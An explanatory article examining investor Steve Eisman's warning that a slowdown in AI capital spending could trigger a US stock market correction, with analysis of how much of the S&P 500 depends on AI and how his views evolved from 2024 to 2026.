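# Steve Eisman's warning that a 30% fall in AI spending could bring a stock market correction

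## What Eisman said, and the market terms needed to follow it

Steve Eisman is an American investor who became famous for betting against US subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit, before the 2008 financial crisis. On 27 November 2026, he said on his podcast that companies driven by artificial intelligence (AI) probably make up at least 60% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. According to press reports, he also expected AI spending to slow by 10% to 30%. Three days later, a news site combined the two figures under a headline about a 30% fall in AI spending and a massive stock market correction. His own statements were milder in some respects and much less definite.

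Eisman made his reputation in 2006 and 2007, when he concluded that a housing crash was coming and shorted the mortgage market, meaning he placed bets that would pay off if it fell (Fortune, 2026). The bets made large profits for him and his firm, FrontPoint Partners, a subsidiary of Morgan Stanley. Michael Lewis told the story in the 2010 book *The Big Short*, and Steve Carell played Eisman, under a different name, in the film. Eisman now hosts a weekly podcast, *The Real Eisman Playbook*. The Information's *Why Wall Street's Big, Bad Bears Aren't Ready to Bet Against AI* counts him among the more prominent critics of the AI boom, but at the end of August he was still "long" (an owner of) several technology shares, including Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. "I'm less long 'cause I've gotten nervous, but I am not short," he told an interviewer, according to Benzinga's *Big Short Legend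 Steve Eisman Warns OpenAI Failure Could Trigger 'Immediate Recession'* (2026).

### The index and the spending

The S&P 500 tracks the shares of about 500 large companies listed in the United States and gives more weight to those with a higher market value, which is the share price times the number of shares that the public can trade. A company's weight is its market value divided by the total market value of all the members. In an index with three members worth $600 billion, $300 billion and $100 billion, the weights are 60%, 30% and 10%. If the largest member loses 20% of its value and the other two don't change, the index falls by 12% (0.6 times 20%).

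An index fund buys every company in its index in proportion to its weight. A company's weight rises with its share price, so one whose shares double takes up more of the fund without anyone deciding that it should. A saver can therefore end up with a large stake in AI after buying what most advisers would call a diversified holding, which is why Eisman addresses so many of his remarks to people who own index funds.

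The other half of the argument concerns capital spending, or capex, which is money a company spends on assets that last for years. For AI these are mainly chips, servers, data centres and their power supply. Much of the money comes from the hyperscalers, which are very large cloud and internet companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta. Lange (2026) gives some of the figures in *'Big Short' Investor Steve Eisman Says OpenAI's Collapse Could Trigger an Immediate Recession*. Microsoft's capital spending for a single quarter was $39.37 billion, about double the $19.39 billion of a year earlier. Amazon's figure for all of 2026 is roughly $220 billion. Alphabet spent $51.36 billion in one quarter, and its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) was minus $9.06 billion, which implies that its operations generated about $42 billion in cash.

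A company's capital spending becomes sales for its suppliers. Nvidia took in $96.22 billion in the quarter it reported in August, including $89.02 billion from data centres. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are at the other end of the chain. Both lose money and need enormous amounts of computing power.

Press coverage of Eisman's warning does not consistently distinguish between a fall in spending and a slowdown in its growth. Suppose a company spends $100 billion one year and $150 billion the next, an increase of 50%. If it spends $130 billion in the third year, its spending has fallen. If it spends $180 billion, its spending has slowed, because it is still growing but only by 20%. The research firm Capital Economics makes this distinction in its forecast that AI investment will slow in 2027 and fall in 2028, which Ma (2026) reported on 8 November in *Stocks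 will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*.

### The statements, from 9 November to 2 December

Eisman estimated the index's dependence on AI at least three times in under four weeks, and each figure was lower than the last. He first said that "65% of the S&P is basically AI", so anyone who owns the index owns AI. He added that investors who trust the index to protect them "are not okay" if something bad happens. The 65% includes utilities, industrial firms and banks that serve the data centres. FitzGerald (2026), in *'65% of the S&P Is Basically AI'*, places the 65% remark three days before a radio show of 12 November, which makes it 9 November.

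In a podcast episode from the same day, Eisman said he had begun to suspect that a collapse of OpenAI would tip the country into "an immediate recession", because "the hyperscalers I am sure would cut back on their capex." He then put a 30% probability on his bear case, the pessimistic scenario, in which the country goes through a full recession and the market crashes. This figure is easy to confuse with the later ones, but it is the chance of a bad outcome, not the size of a cut in spending. According to Lange, he also gave 30% to his bull case, the optimistic scenario, which leaves 40% for everything in between. In early November, he therefore saw a crash as a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome.

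On 20 November, just after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, Eisman seemed to soften his warning. Under Huang, Nvidia had taken stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. All three use Nvidia's products, and critics call this circular financing because the supplier is investing in its own customers. Eisman described the result as a "virtual holding company". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Jensen Huang's Resignation Ends the AI Trade as One Block* (2026) summarises his conclusion that once Nvidia stops propping up its buyers, AI shares will stop moving together and investors will have to judge each company separately. Lange (2026) uses the phrase "no longer one trade" in *Steve Eisman Says "Stock Picking Is Back"*, published on 23 November.

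If that were right, a 65% share would matter much less, because trouble at one AI company would not necessarily drag down the rest. But Nvidia's board reinstated Huang the day Lange's article came out, which removed the reason for expecting AI shares to stop moving together.

The episode behind the headline, "Jensen's Back; AI Review", followed on Friday 27 November. Eisman told his listeners that if you add up every company whose growth AI fuels, "you're probably at least at 60% of the S&P." Phillips (2026) quotes him in *'I Have Not Felt This Gut Punched Since 2008'* and calculates that a retired 63-year-old with $800,000 in an index fund has about $480,000 that depends on AI. Eisman's "probably at least" 60% is consistent with the 65% figure and makes the same claim more cautiously.

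In the summary at the head of the article, Phillips gives Eisman's forecast as a slowdown in AI spending of between 10% and 30%, and says that investors should watch Anthropic and OpenAI, but does not quote him. A second account of the episode, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Steve Eisman on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement and AI Market Risk* (2026), includes the "roughly 60%" figure but no spending forecast. It is mostly about how much the AI supply chain depends on a few customers. Five customers owe 70% of the money due to Nvidia. OpenAI alone accounts for more than half of the $600 billion backlog (signed contracts not yet delivered and paid for) of Oracle, which sells computing capacity. Eisman argued that if either OpenAI or Anthropic stumbles badly enough, the whole supply chain stops.

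On 30 November he released a conversation with Sarah Bianchi, a Washington policy specialist at the investment bank Evercore. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia and Washington Risk* (2026) reports that Bianchi expected political resistance to delay data centre construction by 10% to 20%, not 60% to 80%. The resemblance to Eisman's range may be a coincidence, or it may be a clue to what he had in mind, because hosts often record interviews some days before they release them.

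24/7 Wall St.'s *Steve Eisman: The S&P 500 Is Now a Leveraged Bet on AI Capex* (2026) summarised a later episode, on how to invest in 2027, on 2 December. Eisman argued that about 40% of the index sits in roughly ten companies, so anyone who holds it is making a concentrated bet on AI. ("Leveraged" is a loose word for this, since an index fund borrows nothing.) The figure is lower than 60% because it covers only the ten or so biggest companies. Eisman also repeated the range of 10% to 30% in this episode, but this time as good news. A slowdown of that size in the building of AI capacity would be bullish, he argued, because it would make a bust like the one after 2000 less likely. An S&P 500 fund lost 47.5% in that bust, by Phillips's figures, and needed 6.6 years to recover even with dividends reinvested. Eisman saw little to soften a repeat, since inflation was 3.7%, the Federal Reserve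 was raising interest rates, and households were saving less than four cents of every dollar.

### The headline of 30 November

Between those two episodes, International Business Times UK ran *Steve Eisman Warns AI Spending Could Fall 30%* (Puri, 2026). The rest of its headline says that such a fall could set off a "massive stock market correction". Phillips's account of the same episode says Eisman expects spending to slow, and gives a range of 10% to 30%. The headline gives only the upper figure and describes a fall rather than a slowdown, though it presents the fall only as a possibility. Puri's first paragraph is closer to Phillips, saying that the market's reliance on AI could become a major vulnerability "if corporate spending slows".

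The second half of the headline, about the correction, nearly repeats a phrase from Eisman's August interview. He said that "the market would have a massive correction" if OpenAI failed "tomorrow", though Benzinga notes that he was not predicting this. His remark did not involve a 30% fall in spending.

Eisman came closer to the headline's reasoning in July. According to 东方财富网 (East Money), in *电影《大空头》原型：任何一家科技巨头削减AI支出* (2026), he said US shares would fall "in a straight line" (直线下跌) if any one of the hyperscalers cut its AI capital spending. On the same day, 界面 (Jiemian) reported the remark with "may" in place of "would", in *"大空头"投资人史蒂夫·艾斯曼警告* (2026). Both reports are Chinese renderings of something he said in English, and they differ on how sure he was. Still, he himself linked a spending cut to a market fall four months before the headline.

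Eisman's quoted words don't settle whether he offered the 10% to 30% range as a warning or as a comfort. The quotes establish the 60%, the 65% and his fear of what OpenAI's failure would do, but the range comes from journalists' summaries. After both episodes, journalists wrote of spending slowing, and neither account describes a drop in the number of dollars. The two accounts are also compatible, because a person can expect a slowdown and welcome it. Others on Wall Street took that position in the autumn. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, reported one market veteran's view that limits on the build-out are "healthy for the durability of the AI boom".

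On the most natural reading, Eisman expected AI spending to grow more slowly, or to fall somewhat short of plan, and thought this better than the alternative. If so, the headline nearly reverses his meaning, because the 10% to 30% range applies to the case in which the crash does not come. Puri could not have known this from the December episode, which had not yet come out.

This reading is hard to reconcile with Eisman's view in July that a cut by a single hyperscaler would be enough to sink the market. It is hard to see how the whole industry could slow by 30% without at least one of them cutting. He may have meant that growth would slow across the industry without any company reducing its budget, or he may have changed his mind after the autumn's losses, which had already taken some of the optimism out of prices. His statements on record don't show which explanation is right.

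### Corrections, bear markets and earnings multiples

By market convention, a correction is a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak, and a fall of 20% or more is a bear market. "Massive correction" is not a technical term, but it should probably mean a fall of 20% or more. The S&P 500 had been through a correction before the headline warned of one. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s summary of the 27 November episode, the index had dropped 11.6% from its 6 October peak before Huang's return set off a rally. The Capital Economics forecast would put the index 17% below that peak at the end of 2027, a deeper correction but not a bear market.

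The drop in AI shares needed to produce either result depends on how much of the index they make up. The table uses Eisman's three figures and assumes that all other share prices stay the same.

| Weight of the AI group in the index | Fall in the group that takes the index down 10% | Fall in the group that takes the index down 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (about ten companies) | 25% | 50% |
| 60% ("probably at least") | 17% | 33% |
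| 65% ("basically AI") | 15% | 31% |

The assumption is artificial, because investors sell nearly everything in a panic, and in a calmer decline they may move their money from AI shares into others and hold the index up. But the table shows why the count matters. If AI shares make up 60% of the index, they need to lose only a third of their value for the index to enter a bear market, even if no other shares fall.

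The earnings multiple, which is what investors pay for each dollar of a company's yearly earnings, connects spending with share prices. A share's price equals the company's earnings per share times this multiple. Analysts mostly use the earnings they expect over the coming year. On 24 November the "Magnificent Seven", a group of very large technology companies, traded at 18.8 times expected earnings, the lowest multiple since late 2018, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Halftime Report* (2026). In March Eisman pointed out that Nvidia's multiple was only about 25 despite its extraordinary growth, as Benzinga reported in *'Big Short' Legend Steve Eisman Calls Nvidia's 73% Revenue Growth 'Incredible'* (2026). The S&P 500's multiple was then 21.6.

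Expected earnings and the multiple can fall together, and their effects then multiply. A share with expected earnings of $10 and a multiple of 18.8 costs $188. If expected earnings slip to $9 and the multiple falls to 16 because investors now doubt that growth will last, the price drops to $144, a 23% fall from a 10% cut in earnings. A modest fall in AI spending could therefore, in principle, hurt share prices more than its size suggests. However, a multiple that has already come down has less far to fall.

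### The argument in premises

Eisman's warning, reconstructed from his statements and the headline, consists of six linked claims. The prediction of a market correction depends on the first five. The sixth extends the warning from the stock market to the wider economy, and it could be false even if the other five were true.

1. Companies whose results depend on AI make up at least 60% of the S&P 500 by market value. Eisman said this on 27 November, with a "probably".
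2. Spending on AI will drop by 10% to 30%. Journalists attribute the range to Eisman and describe a slowdown; the fall in dollars comes from the headline.
3. The companies that do the spending have, or will soon have, a reason to cut it. The reason that Eisman stresses most is the weakness of OpenAI and Anthropic, on whose orders much of the building depends.
4. Lower spending would reduce the profits of the companies that supply the build-out, or the multiple that investors pay for those profits, or both.
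5. AI shares would then fall far enough, given their weight, to take the whole index down by at least 10% from its peak. Eisman said in July that a cut by one hyperscaler would do it. By the December account of his views, a slowdown of 10% to 30% is how the market escapes something worse.
6. The lost investment and the fall in share prices would push the United States into a recession. Eisman has predicted this for one case only, the failure of OpenAI.

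## How Eisman's view of AI shares changed between 2024 and 2026

Eisman owned AI shares for most of the boom but gradually came to doubt it. In June 2024 he was not worried by a steep fall in Nvidia's shares. By June 2026 he had turned against the hyperscalers, though not their suppliers, and in November he gave a recession and market crash a 30% chance. He worried mainly about where the money for the spending came from and whether the end customers could pay, and high share prices had little to do with his change of view.

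### A long-term holder of Nvidia, 2024 to early 2026

Nvidia lost $430 billion of market value in three trading days in June 2024. Eisman, then a senior portfolio manager at the investment firm Neuberger Berman, said on television that he owned "a lot" of the shares and that on a chart "you can barely see the correction". *Portfolio manager known for 'The Big Short' isn't worried about Nvidia sell-off* (Semenova and Elbahrawy, 2024) also gives his reason for ignoring the share price, which was then about 40 times Nvidia's expected earnings. Running a hedge fund had taught him that "shorting a stock solely because of valuation is a death wish". He argued that people who buy an expensive share are buying a story, and that they keep buying while the story is intact.

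In April 2025, with tariffs unsettling the market, Eisman had "taken some risk down" in his personal portfolio. But when CNBC asked what would do well over three to five years, he named Nvidia and the private equity firm Apollo, and said AI was in its "very early innings". Benzinga's *Steve Eisman Says Nvidia's 'Best Days Are Not Behind It'* reports that a week earlier he had signalled a move out of AI and into infrastructure because a handful of companies dominated AI. He was therefore already concerned about the concentration he warned about in November 2026, even though he still recommended Nvidia.

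By September 2025, Eisman was comparing the AI boom with the dot-com bubble. He said large technology companies were spending so much that the market might implode as it did in the early 2000s unless AI began to deliver results. Daily Hodl's *Steve Eisman Issues Warning on Large Tech Firm Overspending on AI* (2025) quotes him conceding that the internet analysts of 1999 "were right" about the internet. On this view, the people who paid to build AI could be ruined even if the technology succeeds.

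The following March, he called Nvidia's 73% revenue growth "incredible". The shares fell anyway, and he said their modest multiple "expresses all the doubts now surrounding AI." He was starting to share some of those doubts. According to Benzinga, he regarded the $650 billion that four hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026, up from $450 billion in 2025, as both Nvidia's greatest advantage and its biggest risk. His main worry, though, was that AI would work so well that it might destroy software companies that had borrowed from private credit funds, which lend directly to businesses in place of banks. He estimated that loans for software buyouts made up more than 20% of the $1.8 trillion private credit market.

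### Against the hyperscalers, for their suppliers

In early May 2026, Eisman was still telling listeners not to fear a high market multiple. He argued that technology had grown from 20% of the S&P 500 in 2016 to about 35%, or 50% with Amazon, Google and Meta, and that investors pay more for companies that grow fast. According to *S&P Hits New Highs as Tech Earnings Crush Recession Fears* (2026), a summary of his 8 May episode, he also said that a recession was not imminent, but that "all bets are off" if one came. Six months later, he treated much the same concentration as the main danger to people who own the index.

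Later in May he sold some of his "high-flyers", but did not call a market top or a recession. Chip companies had grown from 14% to over 18% of the S&P 500 since January. Small investors were buying call options, which pay off if a share rises, on the biggest technology companies at the fastest pace since 2021. podcastalpha's *Weekly Wrap Summary from Steve Eisman's Podcast* presents the sale as a response to a market that looked frothy.

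Eisman's view changed most in June 2026, when he said in an interview that the hyperscalers' prospects in AI had undergone "a sea change" for the worse (Tully, 2026, *Steve Eisman says everyone is buying the wrong AI stocks*). Alphabet had paid for $80 billion of AI spending in 2025 out of its own cash flow. In 2026 it planned to spend $180 billion to $190 billion and had raised $85 billion by selling new shares. He also saw no "moats", or lasting advantages that keep customers from leaving, because people switch easily between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. By the rule he had set out in 2024, this was serious because the story itself had changed.

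He still favoured some AI shares. Benzinga's *'Big Short' Star Steve Eisman Turns Bearish On Hyperscalers (But Not Nvidia)* (2026) reports that he compared the hyperscalers to airlines, which need a great deal of capital and have little control over their prices. He preferred companies that sell to the hyperscalers: Nvidia and the network-equipment makers Arista and Cisco. He likened these suppliers to TransDigm, which keeps raising its prices because it is often the only maker of a particular aircraft part.

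The comparison with TransDigm makes the chip makers look safer than they are. An airline has to replace worn parts to keep its planes flying, so TransDigm has customers even in a bad year. Much of what the hyperscalers buy from Nvidia adds capacity, which they can postpone. If AI is as poor a business for them as Eisman thinks, they have a good reason to buy less, and Nvidia would be among the first to suffer. Owning shares in the suppliers while criticizing their customers makes sense only if the customers keep spending anyway.

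By the end of July he was saying that a spending cut by any one hyperscaler would bring the market down. According to 东方财富网, he added that the whole market had become a single bet on AI, and that investors no longer cheered every increase in capital spending as they had a year earlier.

### From price wars to OpenAI and Anthropic

Eisman's language became much stronger in July. According to Webull's *'Big Short' Investor Steve Eisman Says AI Has 'No Moats'*, he spoke of "massive companies spending trillions of dollars for something that may have no moats" and said investors' losses would be "mammoth" if AI did not work out. Late in the month he warned of a price war. The Chinese model Kimi K3 cost about a fifth of what Western companies charged, and he said he would be petrified if he ran Anthropic or OpenAI.

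His guests in that episode, the technology analysts Dan Ives and Gil Luria, disagreed with him. According to Pod Street Week (2026), Luria replied that AI was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $100 billion a year, up from nothing two years before. Ives thought the build-out was only in its third year and would last eight to ten.

From August, Eisman concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies he had said he would hate to run. *Steve Eisman Warns AI Boom Depends On Just OpenAI and Anthropic* (Scott, 2026) reported the new emphasis on 15 August. By the end of the month he was using the phrase "immediate recession", which Mark (2026) put in the headline of *Market Bubble Trigger*. In November, Eisman said he was "starting to think" OpenAI's demise would cause an immediate recession, though he had raised the idea at least ten weeks earlier.

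This put him at odds with Michael Burry, another investor whom *The Big Short* made famous. Burry is concerned about depreciation, the rate at which companies write down the value of their chips as they age. Eisman thought strong demand for chips mattered more for now, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were the boom's weak point. IBTimes UK's *If OpenAI Fails, We'll Have a Massive Correction* (2026) appeared on 6 October, the day the S&P 500 peaked.

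### The scenarios of 9 November

A month later, with AI shares well down, Eisman gave a 30% chance to his bear case, in which the whole economy goes into recession and the market crashes, according to Lange (2026) in *Steve Eisman Says OpenAI's Collapse Could Trigger an Immediate Recession*. Much of the private credit and private equity "chasing AI" would also unwind, so the damage would spread well beyond listed shares. He gave the same chance to his bull case, in which AI presumably earns enough to justify the spending and the boom continues.

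The remaining 40% covers everything in between, including an ordinary correction, because the bear case requires both a crash and a recession. The S&P 500 had such a correction that same month without the rest of the bear case. By Eisman's odds, the chance of a correction was therefore higher than 30%, perhaps much higher, while the chance of avoiding the full bear case was 70%.

His odds also limit how likely he can think OpenAI's failure is. If he were certain that its failure would bring on the bear case, he could not consistently put the chance of failure above 30%. If he were only 75% sure, the limit would be 40%, since 75% of 40% is 30%. In both cases, he would have to think that OpenAI will probably survive.

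How bold the 30% estimate is depends on the period it covers. The United States has had a recession every six or seven years on average since 1945, so a 30% chance would be high for one year but low for a decade. Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of the AI bubble bursting by the end of 2026 at 15% in March, 20% in June and 17% in July, but they were betting on a different outcome, which required three of six events to happen within 90 days. The six included a 50% fall in Nvidia's share price from its peak and the bankruptcy of OpenAI or Anthropic.

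Suppose, using invented returns, that shares lose 40% in Eisman's bear case, gain 25% in his bull case and gain 5% otherwise. At his odds, the average outcome is a loss of 2.5%, which is a good reason to own fewer shares. Yet a bet against the market would lose money 70% of the time. Eisman's choice in August to own less without going short fits odds of this kind.

Eisman's warning is weaker than Puri's headline suggests, and an investor could agree with him and still keep most of their shares. He considers a crash a serious possibility, but he has not predicted one or said that OpenAI will fail. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The S&P 500 Is Now a Leveraged Bet on AI Capex* (2026) reports that by December he was hoping for a slowdown of 10% to 30%.

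### His record since 2008

Eisman's authority comes mainly from one excellent prediction. In 2006 and 2007, lenders were issuing subprime mortgages with teaser rates, which start low and later jump. Many borrowers could afford the payments only until the jump. After that they had to refinance or sell, which was easy only while house prices kept rising. Eisman saw this in time and bet against, among other things, collateralised debt obligations, which are securities that banks assembled from pools of debt such as mortgage bonds.

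Eisman's case on AI is a weaker kind of argument than his case against bad mortgages in 2006. Those mortgages already existed, and their contracts set out when the payments would rise. The danger to AI spending depends on how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn over the next few years, and no contract sets a date by which that will be known. Eisman compares the AI trade to 2008 because the market depends on a single story, but that similarity in mood doesn't show that the loans or the customers are equally bad.

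His later calls have had mixed results. He was right to keep Nvidia in 2024, and by May 2026 the company was worth more than the entire US healthcare sector. His warnings about the market as a whole came too early. Benzinga notes that he raised concerns about bubbles during the Federal Reserve's 2024 rate cuts and again in January 2025, but the S&P 500 was setting records in May 2026 and did not peak until October. Anyone who sold in response and stayed out missed a large gain. His September 2025 dot-com comparison was conditional, so it has not yet been proved wrong, though the hyperscalers later raised their spending plans by about $200 billion.

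Eisman's preference for suppliers worked out badly in the autumn. Nvidia fell almost 25% in the month to 9 November, according to Lange, although its board's investigation of Huang must account for part of that. On 20 November Eisman announced that AI shares would stop moving together, but this prediction depended on a resignation that lasted less than two weeks. These calls are too few to assess his record, but they give more reason to trust his judgement of companies than his market timing.

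### His holdings and his podcast

It is unclear whether Eisman kept his Nvidia and other technology shares through the autumn. On 27 November he demanded that Nvidia's board resign for rehiring Huang, and Phillips quotes him saying that he had not felt so "gut punched" since 2008. He still bets against companies. In May he was short FICO, which sells credit scores, because he expected it to lose its monopoly, and he owned shares in the housebuilder Meritage Homes. His decision not to short AI in August is therefore some evidence of how confident he was.

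Eisman owned Nvidia shares, so he stood to lose money if his warnings scared investors, which is some evidence that he was sincere. But he also earns a living from attracting an audience. His podcast carries advertising, and in May he launched a paid version with a "masterclass" linking private credit to the 2008 crisis. In the podcast's feed, he bills himself as "best known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis", and listeners who fear a repeat are natural customers for the paid version. However, he did not always encourage that fear, and in the same 8 May episode in which he announced the paid version, he told his audience that a recession was not imminent.

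## What it means to say that 60% of the S&P 500 depends on AI

Eisman's 60% includes the entire market value of every company whose growth he judges AI is fuelling, even if AI accounts for only a small part of its business. His 65% figure combined the technology companies with the utilities that power data centres, the industrial firms that build them and the banks that finance them. He left out only consumer staples (food, drink and household goods) and healthcare, "which add up to only 14% of the S&P", as FitzGerald quotes him.

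### Checking the count against the sector weights

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the index, assigns each company in it to one of 11 sectors. The brokerage Schwab (2026) lists the sectors' weights at 30 June, and the last column of the table below compares them with Eisman's description.

| Sector | Weight in the S&P 500 | Eisman's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology | 38.0% | Inside |
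| Financials | 11.8% | Inside, as lenders |
| Communication services (Alphabet, Meta) | 9.7% | Not named |
| Consumer discretionary (Amazon) | 9.3% | Not named |
| Healthcare | 8.9% | Outside |
| Industrials | 8.9% | Inside, as builders |
| Consumer staples | 4.6% | Outside |
| Energy | 3.0% | Not named |
| Utilities | 2.2% | Inside, as power suppliers |
| Materials | 1.8% | Not named |
| Real estate | 1.8% | Not named |

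Staples and healthcare add up to 13.5%, so Eisman's 14% is about right. But if they were the only sectors outside the AI trade, the AI share would be 86.5%, far above any figure he has given. The four sectors he names add up to 60.9%, close to his later estimate, but adding them up is a poor way to measure the AI share because the total includes every insurer, airline and railway in the index and omits Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, three of the biggest spenders on AI.

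A more sensible count starts with information technology, at 38.0% of the index, and adds the largest companies in the two sectors that Eisman didn't name. The three largest stocks in communication services, mostly Alphabet and Meta, make up 78.7% of that sector, or 7.6% of the index. The three largest in consumer discretionary, led by Amazon, add 5.7%. Including all the utilities brings the total to 53.5%. Reaching 60% then requires counting just under a third of the combined weight of industrials and financials, and reaching 65% requires more than half.

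Eisman's figure is therefore possible only if we count every technology company, including those that AI may harm, and treat many banks and industrial firms as if AI were their whole business.

The total also changes with share prices. At the end of February, information technology made up 32.4% of the index and the same four sectors came to 56.6%, according to Schwab (2026). The companies can't have become much more dependent on AI over the next four months, but their shares became more expensive. EconoTimes' *CNA Says S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Fell 6.8% in October* (2026) gives the sector a weight of 38.4% on 29 October, still close to its June level despite that fall.

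### Lists of AI companies

Banks and research firms avoid some of these problems by choosing companies one at a time. The best-known list comes from Michael Cembalest, a strategist at JPMorgan. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) used a version with 41 companies: 29 directly in the AI business, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. In October, these companies made up 48.68% of the index's market value.

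About half is probably the best single estimate of AI companies' share of the index. Bianco concedes that no list is perfect, but this one includes the power suppliers and equipment makers that Eisman wants to count. It still falls 11 percentage points short of 60%, a gap almost as large as the financial sector's share of the index.

Empirical Research Partners' list of 48 large companies that benefit from AI spending gives Eisman more support. The companies are in chips, capital equipment, metals, utilities and computer hardware. Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* reports that the group has beaten the broad market by 174 percentage points since the start of 2024 and produced 42% of the market's return over 12 months. Cambridge Associates concludes that several parts of the market that appear diversified all depend on five hyperscalers.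 This is Eisman's main point, and it doesn't depend on the 60% figure.

The ten largest companies' share of the index is easier to measure than dependence on AI. *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts that share at about 39% in late November, with the five largest at 29%. The ten largest had reached a record 43% in July, according to *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* (Greenberg, 2026). Eisman's December figure of 40% is also for the ten largest. This share shows how much an index fund relies on a few companies, but not all of them rely on AI, and plenty of smaller companies do.

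Carlson (2026), in *It's a Concentrated World*, argues that investors worry too much about concentration. The ten largest stocks made up only 17% of the S&P 500 in 2015, and anyone who sold as that share grew would have missed a long rise. Carlson cites research by Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan, who found that the index did better than average while concentration was rising and worse while it was falling. This is almost arithmetic, because when the biggest stocks rise fastest, they lift both the index and their own weight in it. Investors therefore can't take the finding as reassurance about what happens when those stocks fall.

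In principle, the share of revenue that comes from AI would be a better guide, because it would count only the AI part of a company that also has other business. Nvidia's data centre business brought in about 93% of its sales in the quarter it reported in August. Few other companies can give such a clear figure. A cloud provider's customers rent the same computing service for AI and for ordinary work, and companies define AI revenue differently, so there is no reliable total for the index.

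### Share of earnings growth

The largest numbers are for earnings growth. Alex Altmann, a strategist at Barclays, said in October that AI would supply 75% of the S&P 500's earnings growth next year, with about two-thirds coming from semiconductor companies. *AI to supply 75% of S&P 500 earnings growth next year, Barclays* (Rijo, 2026) doesn't make clear whether that means two-thirds of all the growth or two-thirds of the AI part, which would be half of the total.

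Altmann gave the estimate on a podcast, without a published calculation. Barclays was one of 22 underwriters of Anthropic's share offering, so it had a financial interest in enthusiasm for AI. However, Altmann didn't discuss Anthropic, and he spent part of the podcast warning about strained borrowers.

A 75% share of earnings growth is a much smaller share of total earnings. Goldman Sachs (2026) forecast in May that the index's earnings per share would rise from $340 in 2026 to $385 in 2027, an increase of $45. If AI supplies 75% of that increase, its contribution is about $34, or 9% of the 2027 total. If AI profits instead stayed flat and everything else went as forecast, 2027 earnings would be about $351, which is 9% below the forecast but still 3% higher than in 2026. A fall in AI profits would reduce earnings further. These figures are only a rough guide because they combine estimates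 that two banks made five months apart.

The same caution applies to JPMorgan's figures. *Eye on the Market Outlook 2026* (Cembalest, 2026) credits 42 AI-related companies with 65% to 75% of the index's profits and capital spending since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *'Smothering Heights'* (AdvisorAnalyst, 2026) quotes a version of this claim that also covers share returns, and notes that without these companies the index would have done worse than the markets of Europe, Japan and China.

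Read literally, the claim about profits is hard to believe. If companies worth half the index earned 70% of its profits, their price-to-earnings ratio would be less than half that of the other companies, and investors have not priced AI shares that cheaply. Cembalest presumably means growth in profits. The lower end of the range matches Eisman's 65%, but the two numbers measure different things.

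Estimates for 2026 are lower. Goldman Sachs expected companies that benefit from AI infrastructure to provide about half of the year's earnings growth. Schwab Asset Management's *AI Investment Cycle* (2026) attributes more than half of the growth to the information technology sector. The paper also promotes funds that weight companies by sales and cash flow.

Analysts disagree much more about the rest of the index. Richmond (2026), in *You Think You Own the S&P 500*, reports that without AI infrastructure and energy companies, the forecasts for 2027 show no earnings growth. BNY's *A Broader Foundation for Earnings Growth* excludes only the top beneficiaries of AI capital spending and finds that the other companies' earnings should grow by 15% this year and 11% next year, faster than the index's average of about 10% since 2010.

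Much of this difference must come from the choice of which companies to remove. BNY expects its AI group's earnings to grow by 34% next year. At BNY's growth rates, AI would supply 75% of the index's growth only if the group already earned about half of all profits, so Barclays must be counting a broad set of companies or expecting less from the others than BNY does.

Morgan Stanley's Michael Wilson also thinks growth has spread beyond AI. In May, Fortune (2026) reported his estimate of 16% earnings growth at the median company, the one in the middle of the ranking. A few very large companies can't distort a median, so this is good evidence that ordinary companies were doing well. But some of them were probably selling to data centre builders.

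### Benefiting from AI and depending on AI spending

Eisman's definition covers companies that benefit from AI, but his warning is about companies that would lose value if AI spending fell. These groups only partly overlap. An insurer that uses AI to process claims benefits from the technology, and a glut of computing power might even lower its costs. A steel mill that doesn't use AI could still be badly hurt by a fall in spending. Richmond cites mills that have sold all their rebar, the steel bars that reinforce concrete, to data centre builders.

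Including or excluding Apple changes the count most. Der Stieg (2026), in the newsletter *Beneath the Index*, gives each large company's return for the week to 20 November and the points it took off the index. Those figures imply weights of about 7.9% for Apple, 7.1% for Nvidia and 6.2% for Microsoft. Removing Apple alone would reduce a 60% count to about 52%.

There is a good case for leaving Apple out of the 60%, because it earns most of its money from iPhones and the services that run on them. A fall in AI spending might help it a little by making memory chips cheaper, since data centres also buy them. The index lost 8.6% that week, while Apple lost only 3.9%. Apple shareholders would still suffer in a general panic, but so would shareholders of companies unrelated to AI.

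Microsoft is more exposed, though much less so than Nvidia. If AI disappeared, it would still earn most of its profit from office software, Windows and ordinary cloud computing. The effect on Microsoft would also depend largely on why AI spending fell. Building fewer data centres would leave it with more cash in the short run, but if customers stopped buying AI, it would lose cloud sales and be left with expensive equipment. Its shares fell 7.5% in the same week, compared with 22.9% for Nvidia, whose fall also reflected Huang's resignation.

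A better count would multiply each company's weight by the share of its value that depends on AI spending. Suppose, with invented percentages, that an end to AI spending would destroy 80% of Nvidia's value, 25% of Microsoft's and 5% of Apple's. Eisman's method counts all three companies in full, which gives 21.2% of the index. The adjusted figure is 7.6%. Nobody knows the true percentages, which is probably why people who estimate AI exposure count whole companies.

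Whole-company counting overstates dependence on AI even more for a bank with a few data centre loans. Suppose these loans make up 2% of its lending and the bank loses half of that money in a bust, which is 1% of all its loans. Banks lend mostly borrowed money, so if shareholders' capital equals a tenth of the loan book, the bank loses a tenth of that capital. This is a serious loss, but the bank would keep most of its value.

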